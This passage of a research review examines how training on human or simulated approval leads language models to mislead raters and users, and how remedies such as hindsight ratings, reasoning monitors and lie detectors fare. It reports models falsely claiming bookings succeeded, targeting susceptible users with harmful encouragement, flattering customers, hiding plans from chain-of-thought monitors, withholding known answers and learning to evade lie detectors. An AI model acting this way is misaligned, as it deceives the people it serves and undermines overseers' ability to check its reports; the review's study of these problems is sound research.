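They then changed the set-up for the Chatbot Arena version. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) In this version, the model earned more approval from the reward model while also becoming more accurate.

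Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design, because people who evaluate long texts also work with limited information. The first author pointed out that human judges in earlier research on debate had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They also object that the paper never mentions the missing story, which is nearly right. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, which did include a shortened version, so a reader could not have inferred the problem from the list.

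The defence is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. Raters often lack evidence, and an experiment on partial observation has to withhold something from them. But in the cases that worry developers, the model has more information than the rater. A coding assistant that falsely reports passing tests could have run them, or reported that it hadn't. The reading model could usually be right only by luck, and its task did not let it answer "I can't tell", so training could produce only confident guesses or nothing.

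### What the criticism leaves standing

The evaluators in the reading study had access to the story, but the trained model's arguments still fooled them more often. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute this, but they question whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a model and think the reported effect is probably much too large.

Their own evidence is limited. They retrained the model in only one of the three set-ups, and they did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the new model's mistakes are easier or harder for people to catch.

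Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the new model and the new prompts but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the missing story prevented the model from learning to be right. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in their repeat of the original experiment. The missing story was therefore not enough to reproduce the original pattern, and something about Llama 2 or the old prompts must have contributed. They did not test those two separately. This result is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the missing information was entirely responsible.

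The version without the story isn't reassuring either. Chandna and colleagues count a model as exploiting its reward only if its accuracy falls, while Wen and colleagues also count cases where approval rises without a matching rise in correctness. A model that earns more reward while still guessing would meet this second standard if people also found it more convincing, which only a human study could show.

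The programming result is less affected. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues checked these limits but did not retrain the programming model. However, the model's reward came from two automatic tests, so the result is evidence about rewarding the checks people tend to make, and only indirect evidence about training on their labels.

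A developer can give raters the story when they judge answers about it, but there may be nothing comparable to give raters who have to judge what a model believed. So an experiment that is unrealistic for reading comprehension may be closer to the situation of raters who label deception.

### When the user gives the rating

Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, and the model has no information about the raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, their messages can contain clues about how to please them.

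Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this difference with simulated users. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment, in which he and his co-authors accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the next version on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, and repeated the process until ratings stopped improving.

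In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to talk the user out of the trip. This last tactic might pass a check for false statements, since the assistant can use true remarks, such as one about the weather in New York.

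In another setting, users talked to the model about personal problems. Some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. When Williams and colleagues reduced these users to 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions initially hinted that these users were gullible, but the result did not depend on that wording.

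Raters would have trouble catching this even if every harmful conversation were obvious. If susceptible users take part in 2% of conversations, a rater who reads 20 at random has a 67% chance of seeing none of those conversations. Standard tests were also unreliable for detecting it, because the trained models' scores on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often barely changed. In the 2% version, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

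Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from claiming false successes, but it then learned to discourage people from booking. The filtering model was in effect a second rater, and it missed this new behavior.

The models' written reasoning was little help. When a model gave bad advice to a susceptible user, its reasoning almost always presented the advice as good for that user, even though training had not rewarded the reasoning itself. A rater who read this reasoning might conclude that the model was sincere but mistaken, and it is hard to say whether she would be wrong.

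All the users were simulated, and they rewarded harmful replies because their instructions led them to. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic, but argue that this matters less than it seems because the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to behave this way. That is a fair argument that such targeting could happen, but it doesn't show that real susceptible users give clues as clear as a written description of their character, or that the behaviour would persist if millions of other people also gave ratings.

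### Flattery in a released model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a released update to GPT-4o. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The withdrawal shows that excessive flattery can get through a large developer's checks before release, but it doesn't by itself show which training signal was responsible or how many users came away with false beliefs. Chandna and colleagues say that production systems have learned to mislead people, and attribute this to optimisation for user feedback, not paid raters' labels.

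Paid raters can reward flattery too. The same 2026 paper summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of a large public set of preference labels from Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. These raters had been chatting with the model themselves, so they were paid like annotators but revealed their opinions to the model as users do. Williams and colleagues single out such raters as the main exception to their distinction between annotators and users. Whether the model can learn about the person who will judge its answer probably matters more than whether that person is paid.

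### A sales assistant that usually says yes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to test two models that *RLHS* had trained for immediate user satisfaction. The customer sees three products and their prices and asks for a particular feature. Only the model, acting as the shop assistant, has the list of features, and sometimes the list doesn't show whether a product has the requested feature.

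They focused on the cheapest product, since a customer would be happiest to hear that it had the feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Said yes before RLHF | Said yes after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The list doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. In one conversation, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended the cheapest one that had the filter, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended one at $268, saying it "may meet your requirement", although the list did not specify that this model had the filter.

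"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. To measure it, Liang and colleagues asked each model directly about the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims to the customer. If its claims follow its beliefs, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. A model that consistently says the opposite of what it believes also scores near 0, because it has to keep track of the truth. An index near 1 means the claims are nearly unrelated to the beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The models' beliefs seemed about as accurate as before, but they had less influence on the models' claims.

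This pattern looks more like a sales habit than a tactic, although the experiment did not vary what the customer could check. Training also made paltering (misleading someone with true statements) more common and more harmful. The loss to customers associated with it nearly doubled, and it replaced unverified claims as the most damaging of the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues studied.

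The effect was much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, the four kinds of misleading language increased by about 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. The shop results probably would not carry over in full to a model trained on many tasks, some with checkable answers.

### How 1,200 people labelled the answers

The figures for yes answers come from a comparison with the feature list, so they don't depend on anyone's ability to recognise bullshit. The figures for misleading language do, because they come from a language model's labels. Liang and colleagues checked those labels against people's on 30 scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario for each of the four kinds of misleading language, 1,200 people in all. These people did not label the data used for training.

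The participants hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words, which are vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases". Liang and colleagues attributed this to the task being subjective. Missing evidence is another likely reason, at least for paltering, because the participants saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer. If an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risks, a reader who doesn't know about them can't tell that anything is missing.

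The language model's labels matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of scenarios, depending on the category. But a majority of ten is not a firm standard when agreement is this low. If α is the reliability of one person's label, the reliability of an average over k people is approximately:

kα/(1 + (k − 1)α)

With ten people, this gives about 0.55 for paltering and 0.24 for weasel words. Another ten people could easily have reached a different majority on many of the scenarios. When at least 80% of people agreed, the language model always matched the majority, but those are the easiest cases.

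In a second study, 300 people read the language model's verdict and its reasons before saying whether they agreed. People agreed in between 89% and 96% of individual responses, and the majority agreed in every scenario. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict probably influenced people. The contrast with the first study suggests that when developers show raters a suggested label, much of the raters' agreement with it may come from having seen it.

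### Later experiments with other models and judges

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) found that larger models resisted these incentives better in one setting but exploited them more in two others. The researchers trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters in three of the settings from Williams and colleagues, with half of the simulated users susceptible. In the conversations about personal problems, larger models took less advantage of susceptible users (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). Larger models took more advantage when users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful (0.81), and they also flattered users' political views more (0.72).

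The training method may matter as much as model size. Williams and colleagues picked the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if a user rated it highly enough. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so training could reinforce a harmful reply only if the model already produced it fairly often. This gives more protection to a model that starts out safe. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier and are small by current standards, so it is risky to extend either trend to the models companies now sell.

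Two other papers from 2026 replaced the human rater with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, training a model to satisfy three judges at once raised the share of its wrong answers that they accepted from 41.2% to 73.3%, but did not change its accuracy. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in training, also rose, from 56% to 85%. The model had therefore learned to exploit weaknesses that different judges share, much as the programmers shared a reliance on easy tests.

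Stricter judging can make models withhold answers they know. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models trained with judges at their usual threshold learned 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions, all of which the judge had accepted. A stricter threshold cut this to about one, but for every 100 new questions the models then withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew. A developer who told human raters to reject anything doubtful might see a similar effect. However, these experiments used no human labels, and people may have different weaknesses from AI judges.

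### How large the effect is in ordinary training

Neither side in the dispute over the reading experiment denies that models trained on human approval have an incentive to mislead raters, and several small models have responded to it. It is still unknown how large the effect is in a standard pipeline with paid raters, where both the policy and the reward model have the relevant documents. The 24-point increase in false positives is a poor estimate because it comes from a model that could seldom have answered correctly. The rise in accuracy to 72% is encouraging, but it can't settle the question without human evaluators.

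A model can become more accurate while also becoming harder to check. Suppose people evaluated the retrained model from Chandna and colleagues under the original three-minute limit, and approved wrong answers at the same rates as in the original Chatbot Arena version, 46.7% before training and 70.2% afterwards. Wrong answers would fall from 51% to 28% of the total, and answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from about 24% to 20%, leaving users slightly better off. But raters would catch only three in ten wrong answers, down from more than half, so their labels would be a worse guide for the next round of training.

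## Can raters be given the evidence they lack?

The evaluators on the reading task in Wen and colleagues' experiment might have caught more wrong answers with fifteen minutes instead of three. But extra time doesn't help a rater who has nothing more to read, so researchers have tried to supply the missing evidence, such as the outcome of a piece of advice or the reasoning behind it. Most of these remedies improve labels or behaviour in experiments. They also change what training rewards, so a model may learn to satisfy a better-informed rater in ways the new evidence doesn't reveal.

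### Judging advice after the outcome

When a shop assistant says that a vacuum cleaner has the right filter, the customer's rating at the end of the conversation is partly a prediction about the vacuum cleaner. The assistant can make that prediction more favorable just by talking. *RLHS* proposes that raters give their labels after seeing the outcome. A language model simulates the outcome, since a developer can't let thousands of people buy unsuitable products.

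The two kinds of rating estimate the same quantity, U, the benefit the user eventually gets, but they average over different expectations:

foresight value = average of U over what the rater believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U over what the simulator expects, without reading the conversation

In training, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. The simulator then reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement before a judge compares the service with that of another shop. A false claim that a vacuum cleaner has the filter the customer needs can still persuade the customer to buy it, but the judge now learns that the filter is missing, so the claim tends to earn a bad label.

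The simulator will sometimes be wrong, but nothing the assistant says can cause these errors, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. A consistent error could still do damage. If the simulator always credited one vacuum cleaner with a filter it lacks, the assistant could learn to recommend that vacuum cleaner.

The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Suppose benefits count for less by a factor γ at each later step, and that the benefit in any one step lies between r_min and r_max. Whatever happens after the first N steps can then change the difference in value between two conversations by at most:

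γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 if N is 0, about 1.1 if N is 20 steps and less than 0.05 if N is 50. That is reassuring for a vacuum cleaner, which either has the filter or doesn't, but less so for a slow change in someone's political views, where the later effects may matter most.

The experiments covered the shop, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each setting, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and labelled 10,000 pairs for training. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable product's. When Llama-2-7b was trained in the shop on immediate ratings, satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction fell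 to 0.41 and the average benefit rose to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, which supports the claim that the simulator need not be very accurate.

A separate study tested two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people. Each person had a product requirement, asked one version about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to return the product.

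| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had collected only the first rating would have concluded that the assistants were equally good. This is strong evidence that the timing of a label matters, although people only evaluated the assistants and did not provide the training labels. In another check, the simulated judge's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 69%.

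Hindsight covers only the outcomes that the rater sees. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight claimed that the $950 one was the only suitable choice. The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, because in the simulation she learned nothing about the dishwashers she hadn't bought. *RLHS* also describes a fuller version in which the rater learns about every product, which would have exposed the false claim.

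An outcome is also weak evidence of what the assistant believed. An honest mistake and a lie can lead to the same disappointed customer. If a coding assistant claims to have run tests that it skipped, the code may work anyway, and a rater who knows that it worked would then be more likely to accept the false report.

### Scoring a conversation by the listener's beliefs

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful for training. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure an earlier effect, which is the change in what the listener believes over the conversation. In one task, a language model plays a seller who knows five facts about a house, such as whether it has a garage. Another model plays the buyer. After the seller's turns, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about each fact. The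 score, which they call belief misalignment, is:

score = (false beliefs at the end − false beliefs at the start)/number of the seller's turns

For example, a buyer starts out believing that a house has all five features. The house is big and quiet and has a backyard, but it has no garage or basement, so two of the buyer's beliefs are false. An honest seller corrects both within three turns, and the score is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. A positive score means that the buyer ended up with more false beliefs than before.

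This is close to defining deception by its effect, and it can count misleading answers as deception even when they contain no false statement. In another example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. The support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel", and the customer wrongly concludes that it has one. A language model that judged whether each of the agent's turns was meant to deceive flagged none of them.

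Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception on a five-point scale. Their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment, 0.738 with how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction, 0.672 with the share of turns that a language model labeled deceptive, and 0.609 with the share it labeled false. With so few conversations, the difference between the top two could be chance. The correlations show that belief misalignment matches people's impressions of deception. They are evidence of its accuracy only to the extent that the raters knew the facts and could tell what the listener believed.

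The deception score did badly on a harder test, which compares the same models under different instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues ran eight models on the house task with a prompt that told them to lie and with one that told them to be honest. Five of the eight got a higher deception score with the honest prompt. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training made some models resist the instruction to lie, and that models trying to be honest added so many caveats that they confused the buyer. Both may have happened, but a measure of deception should usually be higher for models that are trying to deceive, so the estimates of the buyer's beliefs may also be unreliable.

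One of Abdulhai and colleagues' own examples supports the same conclusion. A charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and avoids the charity's weaknesses. The donor starts with two false beliefs, that the charity has a full team and that it has helped 100 children. By the end, the donor has two more, that the charity has high overheads and that it isn't planning a kitchen. Abdulhai and colleagues present the resulting positive score as a success in catching omission. But the worker's evasions explain neither new belief, and the second is odd after a conversation that was mostly about the kitchen.

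The example also shows a gap in the formula, which gives a score of zero when a speaker leaves a listener's false belief in place by keeping quiet, because the number of false beliefs doesn't change. Dividing by the number of turns also means a model could lower its score by talking for longer. Two new false beliefs score 1 after two turns but only 0.2 after ten.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the score as a penalty in training. For Llama-3.1-8B on the house task, the most successful method brought the rescaled score down to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, which they report as a 77.6% reduction. That percentage depends on where the rescaled measure puts zero. If they evenly mapped the range they give for raw scores on this task, generally −1 to 0.5, onto 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score about 0.67, and even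 the standard model would on average have left buyers better informed. Training would then have made a fairly informative seller more informative, which is useful but different from removing three quarters of its deception. Average reward on the sales task also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40.

To apply this to ordinary conversations, someone would have to list the facts that matter and know the truth about each. Abdulhai and colleagues could do both because they wrote the scenarios. A coding assistant's developer could list "the tests ran" and check the log, but a user who asks for advice about a divorce may care about facts that nobody has listed.

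### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought sometimes shows what the model was trying to do, which outcomes and listeners' beliefs do not. This makes it the most direct evidence of the model's beliefs and intent that a rater can read. It is much more useful for showing that a model was deceptive than for showing that it was not.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a model's answers are deceptive, and that its reasoning mentions a plan to mislead in 40% of the deceptive cases and 1% of the honest ones. If a rater finds such a plan, the answer is about 91% likely to be deceptive. If she finds none, the chance of deception is still about 13%, not far below the original 20%. Reasoning can look innocent even when the answer is bad. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings usually described their bad advice as good for the user.

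Using the reasoning in training can destroy its value as evidence. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, describe an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to exploit flaws in its reward. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down, and the monitor can't distinguish the two. If the share of deceptive answers with a visible plan fell from 40% to 5% in the invented example, the reasoning would give a rater almost no evidence. Finding a plan would make deception only 56% likely, and finding none would leave it at 19%.

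This is the general argument for keeping reasoning away from anything that sets the reward. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it withholds the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. It also reported lower monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's reasoning is less useful for finding out what the model is doing. So withholding reasoning from graders does not guarantee that it stays informative. Training on answers alone may still affect the reasoning, since the same network writes both. A model that learns to write reassuring reports may start to reason in a reassuring way too. A more capable model may also need to write down less of its reasoning.

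If human raters read a model's reasoning and the reward model reads it too, training will favour reasoning that raters like. If the reward model sees only the answer, training puts less pressure on the reasoning, but the reward model can't use what the raters learned from it. The developer can avoid this choice by using labels based on reasoning only to evaluate models and to select cases for investigation. Even that creates some pressure if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the evaluation finds no problems.

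### Combining a few costly labels with many cheap ones

A full investigation can establish things that no single display shows. An engineer can rerun the tests, read the whole log and repeat the task under different conditions. This might take hours for each answer, so a developer can do it for hundreds of answers but not for hundreds of thousands.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a labelling budget in this situation. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a cheap, error-prone one costs $0.10. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests with known answers. A small language model produced the cheap labels. A larger one, Llama-3 8B, trained first on those labels and then on a separate set of correct ones, so the second stage could fix errors from the first.

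| Budget | Share of labels that should be cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | All | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | None | 87% |

A developer with very little money should buy only cheap labels, because a few dozen correct ones don't teach the model enough. With a large budget, cheap labels are a waste. In between, a mixture is best, because the cheap labels teach the model what the task is, and once additional cheap labels stop helping, correct ones add more per dollar. At $257, a mixture with 90% cheap labels contains about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, so each kind takes roughly half the money.

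The developer can also choose which answers to investigate. Mallen and Belrose used the correct labels on the items that the model was least sure about after the first stage. At $257 this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. The method is also weak for deception, because a model that has learned from misleading labels may be confidently wrong. The developer should therefore also investigate some answers chosen at random.

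Larger models needed fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on one test after training on ten correct labels, the minimum OpenAI's service accepted. It had presumably already learned the subject and only had to learn what the question was. A model may not have an equally clear internal answer to "was this deceptive?", particularly if its beliefs and intentions are unclear.

The results depend even more on the kind of mistakes in the small model's labels. In this experiment, the small model had trained on 8,000 correct labels, so its own labels were better than guesses. If raters who see only the chat consistently prefer the false report, the correct labels would first have to undo what a model learned from the raters' labels.

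Investigated answers can show whether the cheap labels are worth buying. Suppose that raters flag a share q of all answers. If H is their hit rate and F their false-alarm rate on the investigated sample, the true share of deceptive answers is:

p = (q − F)/(H − F)

Raters with the log in the earlier example flagged 75% of deceptive exchanges and 12.5% of honest ones. If they flag 25% of all answers, the formula gives p = 0.2, so a developer could estimate how common deception is from many cheap labels and a small investigated sample. For the raters who had only the chat, H and F were both 30%, so the formula divides by zero, and collecting more of their labels would add no information about deception.

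### Training with a lie detector

A lie detector can reduce the number of investigations by flagging which answers to investigate. Cundy and Gleave tested this with DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of answers written by language models. Each pair responds to a prompt that gives several facts and asks a question about them. In one prompt, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the problem and the other denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if the facts in the prompt directly contradict it, so nobody has to decide what the model intended.

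One study used correct labels for 5% of its data to train a detector on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the rest of the data, the detector checked each deceptive answer before a simulated rater chose between it and a true answer. If the detector flagged the deceptive answer, the rater learned that it was a lie. If not, the rater preferred the lie, as a person might prefer a reassuring report. The rater scored an undetected lie 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

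Cundy and Gleave score an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truth in σ(2 − 1), or 73%, of comparisons. They say that a detected lie beats the truth in about 5%, but their scores give σ(−1 − 1), or about 12%. The 5% figure fits a gap of three points, which is the gap between a detected lie and an undetected one. With either figure, the rater tends to prefer the truth to a detected lie, but the penalty for being caught is smaller than the paper suggests.

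The study compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is on-policy, so the model learns from its own answers, eight per prompt, which a reward model scores. It can therefore discover new answers that score well. DPO is off-policy and adjusts the model directly from fixed preference pairs.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
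| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

These are individual runs. Across the experiments, more than 85% of answers were deceptive with GRPO when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, the rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates, compared with 22% for the original model. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so differences of a few points between low rates don't mean much.

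If the detector catches 70% of lies, lies win only about 30% of comparisons, because they win 12% when caught and 73% when missed. A policy that couldn't anticipate which lies the detector would catch would do better by telling the truth. The policies trained with GRPO mostly lied, so the reward model must have learned some difference between the lies the detector catches and those it misses. This difference is harder to learn with a better detector, because the data contain fewer examples of successful lies, and easier to learn with a more powerful reward model. When Cundy and Gleave gave a more powerful reward model the true scores to learn from, the detector had to catch more lies before training produced honest policies.

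The policy also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

J = R − β × KL

R is the score from the reward model. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers normally use this penalty to stop the text from degenerating. Here it also discouraged lying, because the reference model was mostly honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, raising β lowered the deception rate towards zero, and setting it below 0.05 gave about 90% undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

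The penalty can preserve honesty only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that large developers would keep β high enough, since recent training of reasoning models uses ever lower values. They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, strong regularisation towards a trusted reference model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. The separate monitor matters most if the other measures fail, because a developer who checks the trained model only with the original detector may see very few lies.

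A more sensitive detector catches more lies but also flags more honest answers, which experts must be paid to review. Cundy and Gleave's detector had to flag over 10% of honest answers to catch more than 99% of lies. The study's total includes the expert reviews needed to collect training examples, plus one review for every flagged answer. In the main set-up, half of the answers were lies, and the method needed about 54,600 reviews for 120,000 answers.

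The method looks better when lies are rarer. Suppose that 1% of a million answers are deceptive, and that the detector catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. Experts would review 17,900 flagged answers, including 8,000 of the 10,000 lies. The same number of random reviews would find about 179 lies. But collecting 3,000 lies to train the detector would first take about 300,000 random reviews. The method is therefore worthwhile mainly if the detector keeps working on later batches, which is less likely if the model changes during training.

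The developer could skip the reviews and trust every flag. In Cundy and Gleave's first tests of this, the results were similar as long as the detector caught between 50% and 90% of lies. Above 90%, deception rose again, possibly because the reward model learned more from the many false alarms about what the detector responded to.

The main uncertainty is how far these thresholds apply in other settings. All the raters were simulated, the lies came from one dataset, and the largest model had eight billion parameters. Results showed no clear trend with size across models of one, three and eight billion parameters. The detectors were slightly more accurate in larger models, but Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models would also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed.

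### When people overrule the detector

Cundy and Gleave's simulated rater always accepted the truth once the detector raised an alarm. A real rater who gets an alarm and no further evidence has to decide whether to believe the alarm.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested how people use such advice. They gave 373 participants written statements by other people about events such as a car accident or an operation, half of them deceptive. Next to each statement, participants saw a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector on a scale from certain deception to certain truth, and then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector's verdicts were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

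Loconte and colleagues measured performance as AUC, the chance that a random lie looks more suspicious than a random true statement, so guessing scores 0.5. People with the accurate detector scored 0.76, while the detector alone scored 0.90. People with the inaccurate detector scored 0.57, not clearly different from that detector's 0.54. With good advice, people did far better than they usually do unaided, but they disregarded much of it.

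Participants mostly departed from the detector by rejecting its accusations. With the accurate detector, they moved verdicts of deception about 17 points towards truth on a 100-point scale, but moved verdicts of truth only about 3 points towards deception. This fits the presumption of honesty in Bond and DePaulo's results. Loconte and colleagues add that accusing someone of lying has social consequences, which may be smaller when the accused is a language model. Participants who thought they were better than the detector also departed further from its verdicts.

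The scale may partly explain the effect of confidence that the title claims. Participants departed further from accusations that the detector made with more confidence, but a confident verdict is near the end of the scale and leaves more room to move. Someone who ignored the detector and always chose the midpoint would show the same pattern. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because for verdicts of truth the departure did not grow with confidence. Loconte and colleagues also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a less confident one. With real detectors, confident accusations are usually more likely to be right, so rejecting them would do more harm.

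The detection rate that matters to a developer is the share of lies that end up labeled as lies. If a detector catches 95% of lies and raters accept three quarters of its correct alarms, that share is only 71%, which is in the range where GRPO produced mostly deceptive policies. The developer could instead use the detector's verdict as the label, or send each alarm to someone who has the log. In an earlier study that Loconte and colleagues describe, an algorithm was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

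### What the remedies assume about correct labels

Each remedy could help a rater label the coding assistant's report that "all tests pass", but each depends on something the rater can't check.

| Remedy | What it could show about the report | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | Whether the code failed later | The harm appears in time, and the simulator predicts it without a consistent bias |
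| Belief-change scoring | Whether the user now wrongly thinks that the tests ran | Someone has listed the facts that matter, knows the answers, and can tell what the user believes |
| Reading the reasoning | Whether the assistant wrote that it had skipped the tests | The reasoning reflects what produced the report, and training has not rewarded innocent-looking reasoning |
| Costly and cheap labels | What a full investigation finds in a small sample | The investigation finds the truth, and the cheap labels are not wrong in a consistent direction |
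| Lie detector | Whether the model's internal activity resembles its activity during known lies | The known lies have correct labels and resemble the lies in use, and raters act on correct alarms |

The researchers had correct labels because they had written the product lists and the facts about the house, or had used tests with an answer key. In ordinary use, raters can check claims about what an assistant did against a log. A log doesn't show what the assistant believed, and lie detectors are so hard to validate for the same reason. Pooling what different raters know helps with facts that at least one of them has seen, but none of them has seen the assistant's beliefs.

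A mistake in the first set of labels can also carry through several remedies unnoticed. Suppose raters mistake hedged wording for deception, and a developer uses their labels to both train and test a detector. The detector may appear to catch 95% of lies, but it and the people who rely on it will keep labeling honest expressions of uncertainty as deceptive.
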